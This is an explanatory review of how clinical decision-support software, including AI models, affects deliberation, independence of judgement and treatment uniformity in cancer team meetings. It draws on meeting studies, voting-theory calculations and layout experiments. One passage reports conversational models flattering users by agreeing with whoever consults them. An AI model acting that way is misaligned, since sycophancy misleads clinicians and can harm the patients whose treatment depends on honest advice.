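# How clinical decision-support algorithms affect team deliberation and shared decisions

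## How clinical teams decide and where algorithms enter

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, a risk estimate or a suggested action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists many types, including alerts, sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of a patient's record and help with diagnosis. The FDA envisions the user as a single professional who reads the output and decides.

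Hospitals make many of their harder decisions in groups. Deliberation is the exchange of information, reasons and objections by which a group reaches a decision. A suggestion from software can change which facts come up, who disagrees and how alike the resulting decisions are. Cancer care is a good place to observe this because its group decisions happen on a schedule. Specialists hold regular multidisciplinary team meetings, which some hospitals call tumour boards, and agree on a treatment recommendation for each patient.

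Researchers have studied clinicians answering alone, groups whose members never met but whose answers were combined statistically, and teams that talked to each other. Results from one kind of study may not apply to another. The observational studies of meetings below are all of the third kind, and none tested an algorithm.

### A cancer meeting from start to finish

For *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues (2021) filmed three English cancer teams in 2015 and 2016. Eleven people usually came to the colorectal meeting: four surgeons, three specialist nurses, an oncologist, a radiologist to read the scans, a pathologist to read the tissue samples, and a coordinator who sat at the computer. They discussed about 20 patients in roughly an hour, averaging 3 minutes 20 seconds each.

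New Zealand's national cancer agency, Te Aho o Te Kahu, sets out the full process for handling a case in *Standards for high-quality cancer Multidisciplinary Meetings (MDMs) in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024). Days before the meeting, the lead clinician, the senior professional currently responsible for the patient, files a referral with the reason for discussion, the test results, other illnesses and the patient's preferences. That clinician or a briefed deputy presents the patient at the meeting; if neither can attend, the team does not discuss the case. If someone has requested a formal review, the radiologist and pathologist show their findings and state whether they agree with the original reports. The chair invites input from the other disciplines and seeks a recommendation that everyone can accept. The coordinator or a junior doctor records it during the meeting, along with any alternative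 opinions. Within two weeks, the lead clinician takes the recommendation to the patient, who may choose something else.

Clinical teams often discuss real cases with only a few disciplines contributing. Of the 24 case discussions that Soukup and colleagues transcribed from three teams, 54% involved only two or three disciplines, and 8% involved all five that British guidelines expect to contribute. In two of the eight colorectal cases, which were among the fuller discussions, a surgeon introduced the patient, then the surgeon, pathologist, nurse and radiologist talked, and a surgeon stated the decision. Nurses spoke in 46% of the 24 discussions and never announced a decision. In two cases nobody announced one, which leaves the coordinator to work out what to record. The sample is small and the researchers picked cases of similar length, so the percentages are rough.

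Time per case varies considerably. Gouliaev, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark*, timed 69 cases at a mean of 5 minutes 5 seconds. The French meetings in *Patients’ Non-Medical Characteristics Contribute to Collective Medical Decision-Making* averaged 7 minutes per case. Walraven, van der Hel and colleagues (2022), in their systematic review of 74 studies, *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, cite British head and neck meetings where discussions lasted from 15 seconds to 8 minutes, with a mean of 2 minutes. The team has to take in anything software adds to a case within that time.

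Under the New Zealand rules, a team whose members disagree should seek consensus and record if it does not reach one. In practice, one person often seems to decide. In a Korean survey that Walraven and colleagues cite, 179 team members reported that the physician in charge of the patient made the final decision in 69% of cases where opinion was split. Fewer than one in five of the people invited had answered, so the figure is uncertain. In a smaller study, the chair also helped settle such cases. Open disagreement may be uncommon, since nearly half of the British coordinators in *The cancer multi-disciplinary team from the co-ordinators' perspective* thought that it did not happen very often. Their impression could reflect either agreement or members keeping their objections to themselves.

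### What observers have found in meetings without algorithms

Many observers of these meetings use a scoring sheet. In *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016) applied one to 1,045 patient reviews by four London teams (breast, colorectal, lung and urological cancer) between 2010 and 2014. Surgeons trained in the method sat at the back and rated 13 items from 1 to 5. Six items covered information about the patient: history, scans, pathology, other illnesses, psychological and social circumstances, and treatment wishes. The other seven covered the contributions of the chair, surgeon, oncologist, nurse, radiologist, pathologist and coordinator. The outcome measure was whether the team reached a clear treatment decision, recorded as yes or no.

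The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, and found four clusters. One covered radiology (the scans and the radiologist's input), another pathology, and a third how the chair and coordinator managed the meeting. The fourth combined the patient's views, circumstances, history and other illnesses with input from oncologists, nurses and surgeons. The four clusters accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. After adjustment for cancer type, each predicted whether the team would reach a decision (p < 0.001 for each), with meeting management contributing least.

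All the chairs were surgeons, and chairing scores tended to be lower for cases to which surgeons contributed more (r = −0.19). Soukup and colleagues suspect that chairing and giving a specialist opinion compete for the chair's attention. The correlation is weak, though, and they acknowledge that a senior chair's authority over colleagues also needs study.

The London teams knew that someone was scoring them, which may have improved their behaviour. The lack of outcome data is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a baseline against which to judge an algorithm, since a team can reach a clear decision that is wrong. Tran, de Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising the quality of multidisciplinary team meetings*, found this limitation in all the studies they reviewed. It is also uncertain whether the meetings lengthen lives. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2011), in *Cancer Multidisciplinary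 Team Meetings*, found only one randomised trial that reported survival, with 88 patients and no significant difference, and Walraven and colleagues still saw no strong evidence of a survival benefit in 2022. Research therefore gives a decent account of what helps a team reach a decision, but little evidence about what makes that decision right.

Ending with exactly one recommendation is not always a good sign. Hahlweg, Didi and colleagues (2017), in *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings*, observed teams discussing 249 cases in Hamburg. The teams gave one recommendation in 64% of cases, none in 25% and more than one in 10%. They were more likely to give several when members showed more uncertainty about treatment. Written records can omit such alternatives, as in an earlier German study in the systematic review, which found teams that discussed several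 options but documented only one.

The same review describes a New Zealand study of 106 case discussions, in which researchers identified six sources of authority that speakers appealed to: encountered (the speaker has met the patient), technological, research evidence, lived experience, interpreter and referral. When these conflicted, having met the patient and having clinical experience were decisive. An algorithm's output would presumably count as technological authority or research evidence, so a doctor who knows the patient could overrule it fairly easily. That is a guess, since the study involved no such software. The doctor would also have to be there, and in the French meetings the physician in charge was present for only 61.4% of 290 cases.

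Even before any software is introduced, some team members find it hard to speak up, meaning to voice a doubt or contradict what colleagues say or do. In focus groups that Walraven and colleagues summarise, allied health professionals said their information received too little time and respect, and that they found it easier to contribute when a colleague invited them. Specialist nurses attended three of the six meetings that Gouliaev and colleagues observed but took no part in the discussion. Information about the patient's own view of treatment had a mean score of 1 in Denmark and 1.41 in Norway, where the lowest possible score was 1. One likely reason is that many of these patients had not yet heard their diagnosis.

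### Six forms of decision support

The software varies in how much of the decision it leaves open. Some of the examples here come from FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

- A risk score estimates the chance of an event and leaves the action to the clinician. One example predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.
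- A single recommendation names one action, such as a specific antibiotic for a patient with given symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.
- A ranked list shows a set of diagnoses or treatments in an order that signals which the algorithm prefers.
- A default order is already selected on the screen and takes effect unless the clinician changes it.
- An order set is a prepared bundle of orders for a given condition, which the hospital offers to every clinician who treats it.
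- A conversational model answers questions in ordinary language, and can also summarise a record or draft a treatment plan.

US law regulates only some of the tools in this list as devices. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria, two of which matter for deliberation. First, it must support the clinician's judgement without directing it. The FDA accepts a list or a prioritised list of options, but not a single specific output, although it does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Second, clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

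The second requirement reflects a worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Faruq and Deoras count both following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared as automation bias, and they expect it to grow when a decision is urgent. Trials with individual physicians have measured it. However, the review that the FDA asks for happens after the clinician has read the suggestion. Independent judgement in the stricter sense is an opinion formed before seeing the algorithm's suggestion or hearing colleagues, and a good explanation on the screen cannot restore it.

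### Before the meeting, during it, and at the order screen

Software can first enter through the file that team members read before the meeting. TrustedMDT, an experimental system from the University of Oxford, has three linked AI agents: one summarises the patient's record, one works out the stage of the cancer and one drafts treatment recommendations. A member who reads the draft before thinking about the case no longer has an independent judgement to bring, though many members would not have formed one even without the draft. In a survey of radiologists that Walraven and colleagues cite, only 44% looked at more than 70% of the cases beforehand; the others mainly lacked time.

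During a meeting, the whole team can see an algorithm's output at once. Patkar and colleagues described an early system, MATE, which the Royal Free Hospital in London was trying out in its breast cancer meetings. It compared the patient's data with guidelines in real time, highlighted the options it recommended and linked each to the evidence. TrustedMDT runs inside Microsoft Teams, which the Oxford meetings already use, so members can add information and question the reasons for a recommendation as they talk. Its approved pilot covers anonymous cases and then simulated meetings. In both designs the clinicians make the decision. Researchers often assess such systems by concordance, the share of cases in which an algorithm's recommendation matches the team's decision. Concordance can be high because the team and the software were both right, because they made the same mistakes, or because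 the team simply followed the recommendations.

The last point of entry is after the meeting, when someone turns the team's recommendation into orders for drugs, scans and procedures. That person often works alone and may not have heard the discussion. Under the New Zealand standards, records should be especially clear for treating clinicians who were absent. Default orders and order sets mainly enter at this stage, where a preselected dose or test can change what the patient receives without the team having discussed it. Risk scores, single recommendations, ranked lists and conversational models can appear at any of the three stages, and a drafted plan can bring a default or a standard bundle into the meeting.

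### Two meanings of "shared" and two of "uniform"

Doctors use "shared decision" both for a decision that clinicians reach together and for one that a clinician reaches with the patient. *Enhancing patient involvement through shared decision-making* (2026) reports a survey on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that distinguished the two. The most common preference among clinicians (46.1%) was to decide with the multidisciplinary team while considering the patient's opinion. Among patients, 30.8% wanted to decide with their physician and 24.9% with both physician and team. A decision can therefore be shared widely among clinicians but barely with the patient, or the reverse. How clinicians convey the team's choice to the patient also matters, because some present it as the only option even when the team discussed others that were equally valid.

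"Uniform orders" can also mean either that every clinician sees the options ranked in the same order or that every patient with a condition gets the same medical orders. The sections that follow cover both meanings and both kinds of shared decision.

One kind of uniformity can easily occur without the other. Software may rank treatments differently for each patient and still show five specialists the same ranking for the patient in front of them. If the ranking is wrong and they follow it, they make a shared error, meaning the same mistake by several clinicians on one case. The group then incurs a dependence penalty, which is the accuracy it loses because its members' errors are correlated rather than independent. An order set makes treatment alike across patients, whichever doctor opens it, and all of those doctors can easily overlook a drug that the set omits.

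Some of this sameness is deliberate. Britain adopted cancer meetings after reports in the 1990s exposed wide variation in patients' care, and Patkar and colleagues proposed software for those meetings partly because treatment still varied between teams. A hospital may want similar patients to get the same well-supported treatment, and it can achieve this without having all the specialists who check the treatment start from the same suggestion.

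## Theory: what one shared suggestion does to a group's judgement

Colleagues can outvote a specialist who misreads a scan, provided they do not misread it too. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet formalised this idea in his jury theorem, which covers majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

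The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares a group's votes to independent tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. More tosses make a correct majority more likely. If everyone copies a single toss, a hundred votes contain no more information than one.

Keeping voters apart is not enough to make their errors independent. Two radiologists who never speak may both miss a tumour because the scan is blurred, or because they trained with the same textbook. Such common causes usually make errors coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version of the theorem that allows for them. In that version, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the shared evidence favours the right answer. If the evidence misleads the typical voter in one case out of ten, even a very large group gets about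 a tenth of its cases wrong.

A suggestion that the whole team sees is another common cause of its members' judgements. A small model can show how its effect depends on its accuracy and on how often people adopt it. The model requires a question with one right answer, such as whether a nodule is malignant, so it is less well suited to a choice between several acceptable treatments.

### Three clinicians and one AI

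Theorists often represent a common influence as an "opinion leader" who does not vote, but whose answer each voter copies with a fixed probability. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) derives how strongly this copying correlates the votes. The following example is the author's own calculation. The opinion leader is an AI, and the voters are three clinicians answering a yes-or-no question. They are a computed group, meaning that they do not discuss the question and the majority answer counts.

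Working alone, each of the three clinicians is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

Now suppose all three clinicians see the same AI's answer. Each adopts it with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone. When the AI is right, a clinician is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the majority is right 96.0% of the time. When the AI is wrong, a clinician can be right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the majority is right 19.1% of the time.

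Suppose the AI is 70% accurate, like the clinicians. The majority's accuracy is 0.7 × 96.0% + 0.3 × 19.1% = 73.0%, more than five percentage points lower than without the AI. Each clinician is still right 70% of the time, so a study that measured only individual accuracy would detect no harm. With an 80% accurate AI, individual accuracy rises to 76% and the majority's to 80.6%. Both figures are higher than without the AI, but three clinicians with 76% accuracy and independent errors would reach a majority accuracy of 85.5%.

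| Arrangement | Each clinician's accuracy | Group's accuracy | Majority accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| All see a 70% AI first | 70% | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| All see an 80% AI first | 76% | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| Clinicians answer first, then a formula adds the 80% AI | 70% | 84.7% | Not applicable |

The gap between the last two columns is the dependence penalty. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, define it for three-person majority votes as d = P − A. A is the accuracy that the majority achieves, and P is the accuracy it would have if the members' errors were independent. If the members' individual accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

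P = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁(1 − p₂)p₃ + (1 − p₁)p₂p₃.

The penalty here is 5.4 points with the weaker AI and just under 5 with the stronger one. (Among real trainees, whose votes they combined by computer, He and colleagues measured penalties of 2 to 6 points.)

The AI improves these three clinicians' accuracy as a group only if it is right more than about 77% of the time. When it is right between 70% and 77% of the time, each clinician becomes more accurate but their majority decision becomes less accurate.

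A larger group can lose more accuracy this way. The English colorectal meeting described earlier usually had eleven people. If eleven clinicians judged independently, each with 70% accuracy, their majority would be right 92.2% of the time. If they all first saw the suggestion of the 80%-accurate AI and copied it as often as before, that figure would drop to 81.1%, even though each clinician's own accuracy had improved. With still more clinicians, the group's accuracy would fall towards the AI's own 80%, because the majority would almost always follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

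Karge's condition for a very large group to avoid this is that the probability of copying must be below m/(1 + m), where m is the margin by which voters judging alone favour the right answer over the wrong one. For these clinicians, m is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so they must copy the AI less than about 29% of the time.

His formulas also give a correlation between any two clinicians' votes of 0.36 with the 70% AI and 0.32 with the 80% AI. *Odds Law* (2026) converts a correlation γ among n voters into an effective number of independent voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), based on how much the vote share fluctuates. With the 80% AI, three clinicians count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as about three.

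### Clinicians answer first

The same three clinicians and the same 80%-accurate AI can do better if the clinicians answer before seeing the AI's answer and a formula then combines all four answers. If all the errors are independent, the best formula weights each answer by its log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. A clinician who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the AI gets ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

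The AI and one clinician together (2.23) outweigh the other two clinicians (1.69), but three clinicians (2.54) outweigh the AI, so the clinicians overrule it only when all three disagree with it. The combined answer is correct if the AI is right and at least one clinician agrees (0.8 × (1 − 0.3³) = 77.8% of cases), or if the AI is wrong and all three clinicians are right (0.2 × 0.7³ = 6.9%). The total is 84.7%, four percentage points more than when everyone sees the AI's answer first.

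The extra accuracy comes from judgements that would be lost if clinicians copied the AI. When each clinician adopts the AI's answer 60% of the time, an average of only 1.2 of the three votes reflect a clinician's own view. Recording opinions before showing the AI's answer can preserve the other 1.8, if the team has time.

If the AI is only as accurate as one clinician, adding it as a fourth equal vote, with ties broken by a coin toss, leaves accuracy at 78.4%. The only benefit is avoiding the drop to 73.0% that occurs when the AI's suggestion is shown first.

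### If the AI makes the same mistakes

These results depend on the assumptions that the clinicians' own errors are independent of each other, that clinicians copy the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, and that whoever sets the weights knows how accurate everyone is. Real clinicians may well reject a suggestion that looks absurd, which would reduce the harm. But they may also rely on the AI most in hard cases, which could be where it fails.

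The most important assumption is that the AI's errors are independent of the clinicians'. Software that learned from doctors' past diagnoses, or that reads the same blurred scan, will probably get some of the same cases wrong. Suppose one case in five is misleading, as when a harmless nodule looks malignant. Clinicians are right on 80% of ordinary cases and 30% of misleading ones, while the AI is right on 90% and 40%. Overall, clinicians are still right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

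The author calculates that the majority of three clinicians is now right 76.0% of the time without the AI, 79.6% when they see the AI's answer first, and 81.1% when they answer first and the answers are then combined. The advantage of answering first has shrunk from four points to one and a half, because on misleading cases the clinicians' own opinions are usually wrong in the same way as the AI's. A hospital that wants an AI to correct its doctors' errors therefore needs to know which cases both get wrong, and it can't tell this from their separate accuracy scores.

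Consulting a second AI may add little. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, note that language models often make errors on the same cases. In their model, these shared errors mean that majority voting still makes some mistakes, however many members are added. A team should therefore be less reassured when two such systems agree than when two independent ones do.

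### Discussion can help or mislead

Voting models leave out discussion, in which members can correct a misreading or explain why a treatment would fail for a particular patient. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which one-minute discussions in small groups improved combined answers compared with independent individual judgements.

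Discussion also makes opinions more alike, which complicates the case for independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ideal deliberation as the sharing of sources. If a radiologist explains a scan and a nurse reports how frail the patient is, everyone ends up relying on the same, broader evidence, so their final views are correlated but better informed. People who all copy an algorithm's suggestion may agree just as closely without having learned anything from each other. Researchers cannot tell these groups apart from the final votes alone, so they also need to record what members thought before the discussion and what they said during it.

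Anchoring, the pull of the first number or option a person sees on their later judgement, can affect members before anyone speaks. A radiologist who reads a risk score of 80% before opening the scan may settle on a higher estimate than one who opens the scan first. If the whole team reads the same score, anchoring pulls everyone in the same direction. Groups can also fix on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the well-documented reasons why groups fail to use what their members know. A recommendation on the screen can become that favourite before the lead clinician has presented the case.

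Conformity means going along with a group to preserve harmony, or because the others presumably know better, without being persuaded by their reasons. It begins once members know each other's views. *Better Together?* (2024) describes a group of volunteers deciding whether an AI system should be deployed. One member remarked that AI was inevitable, another switched sides for the sake of harmony and a third followed, so the group adopted what had been a minority position. This was only one group of lay people, but they discussed the decision together, and the transcript shows members changing their votes without a new argument.

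A shared suggestion could strengthen conformity in a clinical team. Someone with a doubt would have to contradict both their colleagues and the software. The colleagues' agreement would also look like several independent judgements, even if they were all repeating the software's output. Junior staff and nurses, who often find it hard to speak up in team meetings, would probably feel this pressure most.

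Conversational models tend to agree with whoever is using them, so two doctors with opposite hunches could each be encouraged and drift further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that this flattery does push choices apart, but that AI advice still made people's choices converge overall. One explanation is that users expected the flattery and corrected for it.

### Facts that only one member knows

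A "hidden profile" is a problem in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what individual members know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a version with three judges and two candidates, which works equally well with three specialists and two treatments.

Treatment A has six points in its favour and three against. Treatment B has three in favour and six against, so A is clearly better. However, all three specialists know A's three drawbacks and B's three advantages, while each of the other twelve facts is known to only one of them. Each specialist therefore sees two points for A and three against, and three for B and two against. Since they all prefer B, a vote would choose B unanimously, and so would a formula that weights votes by confidence. Collecting opinions before showing the AI's answer, which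 worked well in the earlier example, would not help here either, because the members have to exchange facts to discover that A is better.

Groups are poor at pooling information that only some members have. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Groups spend much of their time repeating what everyone already knows. The problem also affects medical teams. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review, describes an experiment from 2000 in which diagnostic teams mentioned more shared than unshared information about a case. They were also less likely to diagnose it correctly when members had limited information, and experience made no significant difference. *Zoom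 and its Discontents*, on meetings in children's cardiology, gives how the patient is feeling now as an example of something only one member may know.

Software could make this worse or better depending on what it reads. Suppose an algorithm reads only the six facts that all three specialists know. It finds three points against A and three for B, so it recommends B more strongly than any of the specialists would. Its output only repeats what they had already counted, but it looks like new evidence. Something similar could happen in a cancer meeting if the software reads the referral form that everyone has received, but the nurse's conversation with the patient last week isn't in the record.

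An algorithm that reads all eighteen facts would recommend A. It would help more if it also showed the facts, since the specialists could then check them and see why their first impression was wrong. A summary that finds an old test result could do the same without recommending anything. For hidden profiles, then, it is useful to ask whether a tool brings in information that the team would not otherwise have discussed.

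Software can also help a group decide when it lacks the information to find the answer itself. Córdova and colleagues gave 138 online groups of three people a hidden profile about hiring, in which each member's information pointed to a different candidate. Some groups had a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too fast. The model had no access to the candidates' attributes. Of the groups with the model, 56.5% unanimously chose the right candidate, whether it addressed the whole group or messaged members privately, compared with 32.6% of groups without it.

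When the model addressed everyone, groups revealed 2.3 of the privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. Private messages did not significantly increase this number, but they roughly halved how often groups repeated facts everyone already had. Some of the improvement may come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose correctly, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. The participants were also strangers typing in a chat, with no patient and no senior doctor. Still, the experiment suggests that a tool can support discussion without giving the group an answer to copy.

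### Algorithmic monoculture and its critics

The same worry applies on a larger scale when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. People often compare this to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

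In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. The evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas an independent ranking would bring new information. A more accurate first firm is also more likely to hire the best candidate, which leaves the second with a weaker pool. Kleinberg and Raghavan turn these two intuitions into formal conditions. They prove that, wherever the conditions hold, some algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators and each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, but the average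 quality of the people hired would be higher if neither firm used it.

The theorem does not apply directly to a cancer meeting. Firms compete for people whom only one of them can hire, whereas a clinical team makes one joint decision about a patient, and two patients can usually receive the same drug. The three-clinician example still leads to a similar conflict. If the AI is between 70% and 77% accurate, each member has a reason to consult it, but the group would be better off if none of them did. Monoculture may also weaken second opinions. Two independent systems that are each wrong in 20% of cases are both wrong in only 4%, but if two hospitals use the same system, a patient who goes to both gets the same wrong suggestion twice in 20% of cases.

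Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find the case against monoculture weaker than many people think. They point out that human evaluators already share biases and information, so replacing them with an algorithm reduces independence less than models of monoculture assume. They also argue that a single system can contain the diversity critics want to preserve if it combines several algorithms.

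In a simulation of hiring with 1,000 candidates, one arrangement gave every firm the same noisy estimate of each candidate's quality, another gave each firm its own estimate, and a third gave all firms the average of those separate estimates. The shared average performed best because every decision drew on all the information, while a firm with its own algorithm used only a fraction of it. The separate estimates were a close second, and the single shared estimate was further behind.

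This is a strong reply, and it holds in the clinical example too. A good enough algorithm can more than make up for lost independence, at least in a small group. If an ensemble raised the shared AI's accuracy to 90%, three clinicians who saw its answer first would reach a correct majority decision 88.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% without AI. They would still do slightly better, at 91.0%, if they answered first and then combined their votes with the AI's.

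Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such an ensemble may be too expensive, because it requires collecting all the different data the separate algorithms would have used. They expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise proves a limit on the loss of welfare in a hiring market and finds no grave risk there. Hospital teams have much less of this protection from competition, because their members generally use the software the hospital has bought, and a doctor earns no obvious reward for noticing what it misses.

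The component models must also fail on different patients. Models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about an individual, but *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) warns that developers who follow the same conventions produce models that behave alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to get several accurate models from one dataset without having them all fail on the same person. If an error comes from randomness in the training procedure, retraining on the same data can produce a model that avoids it. If the data contain nobody from a rare group, all the models may fail on that group, and only more data can help. A clinician who has treated such patients may recognise the mistake, but is less likely to after adopting the algorithm's answer.

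## Experiments on the order, grouping and number of suggested options

The three-clinician example assumed that each clinician copied the AI's answer 60% of the time. In practice, the rate depends partly on where the suggestion appears in a list, whether it shares a line with other options, whether it is already selected, and how many alternatives appear beside it. Some layouts are accidental. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, describes an imaging menu that listed a CT scan of the abdomen above a scan of the abdomen and pelvis because the options were in alphabetical order. Researchers suspected that this order led doctors to sometimes choose the abdomen-only scan when they wanted the combined scan. They added a space to the combined scan's name, which moved it to the top.

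The studies below recorded what individual clinicians chose or ordered. None recorded a discussion between colleagues, so the results can only suggest how a list of suggested options might affect a team's discussion.

### Position

In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) gave 70 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) four difficult written cases each. The residents first wrote down the diagnoses they were considering. They then consulted Quick Medical Reference, a program that suggests diagnoses, in whatever way they liked, and revised their lists. The researchers saved the last screen each resident viewed and counted the correct diagnosis as prominent if it was among the first ten listed.

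In the 272 consultations that Berner and colleagues could analyse, changes in the residents' diagnoses were related to whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the program's top ten. The residents' initial ideas still strongly influenced them. Berner and colleagues did not assign positions at random. The list depended on how each resident used the program, and residents who had already thought of the correct diagnosis were more likely to get the program to display it prominently. This makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

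Users still influence the rankings they receive. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared where 21 language models ranked the correct diagnosis with and without a clinician's input. Expert input improved the diagnosis's average rank in 20 models and put it in the top three more often in all 21. Misleading input worsened its average rank in 17 models and put it in the top three less often in all 21. If a doctor shares a hunch with a model before a cancer meeting, colleagues may therefore mistake the model's ranking for an independent opinion when it partly reflects that hunch.

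Physicians seem to care most about which item is listed first. In *Learning the Preferences of Physicians for the Organization of Result Lists* (2018), six senior physicians compared hypothetical lists of three research articles, which differed in whether the articles were relevant and whether they were in the right order. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate how much each place mattered to the physicians. The first place mattered a lot. In second place, the physicians preferred the right article but were fairly satisfied with any relevant one, and they cared little about the third. Six people's stated preferences about articles are weak evidence of how doctors read lists of treatments. But if doctors read those lists in the same way, a team might barely discuss the third option even when the algorithm scored it almost as high as the first.

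The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in routine care in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top-ranked one in 60.9%, so when they chose from the list, they took the first item about 72% of the time. This is consistent with a preference for the top item, but a good algorithm usually puts the right answer first, and clinicians may have chosen it because it was right.

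Order and correctness are also confounded in *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey in which Italian physicians agreed most with ChatGPT's first diagnosis, which was the correct one. They agreed more with the third diagnosis (mean score 2.57) than with the second (1.82), so agreement did not decline steadily down the list.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared a ranked list of diagnoses with a single answer. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help from AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little explanation, five diagnoses in order of likelihood with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step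 reasoning.

When the single diagnosis was wrong, 25% to 31% of the radiologists' answers matched it, depending on whether its explanation was sound. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, 63% to 80% matched it, although the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those seven cases. Overall, radiologists with the list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but the difference was not significant. Step-by-step reasoning increased accuracy by 12.2 points.

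These figures suggest that the first diagnosis on the list strongly influenced the radiologists, but Spitzer and colleagues never shuffled the five diagnoses. The formats also differed in length, reasoning and accuracy. The list began with a wrong diagnosis in seven cases and the single answer was wrong in five, so the percentages cover different sets of mistakes, some of which the radiologists might have made unaided. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists were correct 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis.

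Moving an option up a list did not increase its use in one hospital study, described in the review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023). The hospital wanted doctors to use more of a fluid called lactated Ringer's solution, so it moved the fluid above saline on the selection list. Its use fell from 17% to 4% of patients, probably because the later patients needed less fluid and doctors in the emergency department had often ordered it already. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers would have to show clinicians the same options in random orders, and none of these studies did.

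### Grouping

A menu can list some options separately and group others on one line. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on this kind of grouping by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Eighty-four primary care clinicians around Chicago read seven short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory infections and chose treatments from a menu.

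For patients who did not need an antibiotic, the menu either listed over-the-counter medicines individually and grouped the prescription drugs, or did the reverse. For patients who did need one, the menu did the same with narrow-spectrum antibiotics, which act on few kinds of bacteria, and broad-spectrum ones, which act on many. Each clinician saw a randomly assigned version.

Clinicians chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped those treatments together than when it listed the same treatments individually (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 20.1). The true effect could therefore be small or very large. About half of the invited clinicians did not respond, and those who did were choosing treatments for hypothetical patients. Still, random assignment makes this experiment better evidence about layout than any of the studies of position.

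Altinger and colleagues suggest that the number of lines might matter because options that take up more of the menu are more noticeable, and because clinicians may read the layout as an implicit recommendation. A cancer meeting could face the same problem if its summary listed three drug regimens on separate lines but put all the surgical options on one. However, a surgeon at the meeting could object and explain what the different operations involve, whereas the clinicians in the experiment had only the menu.

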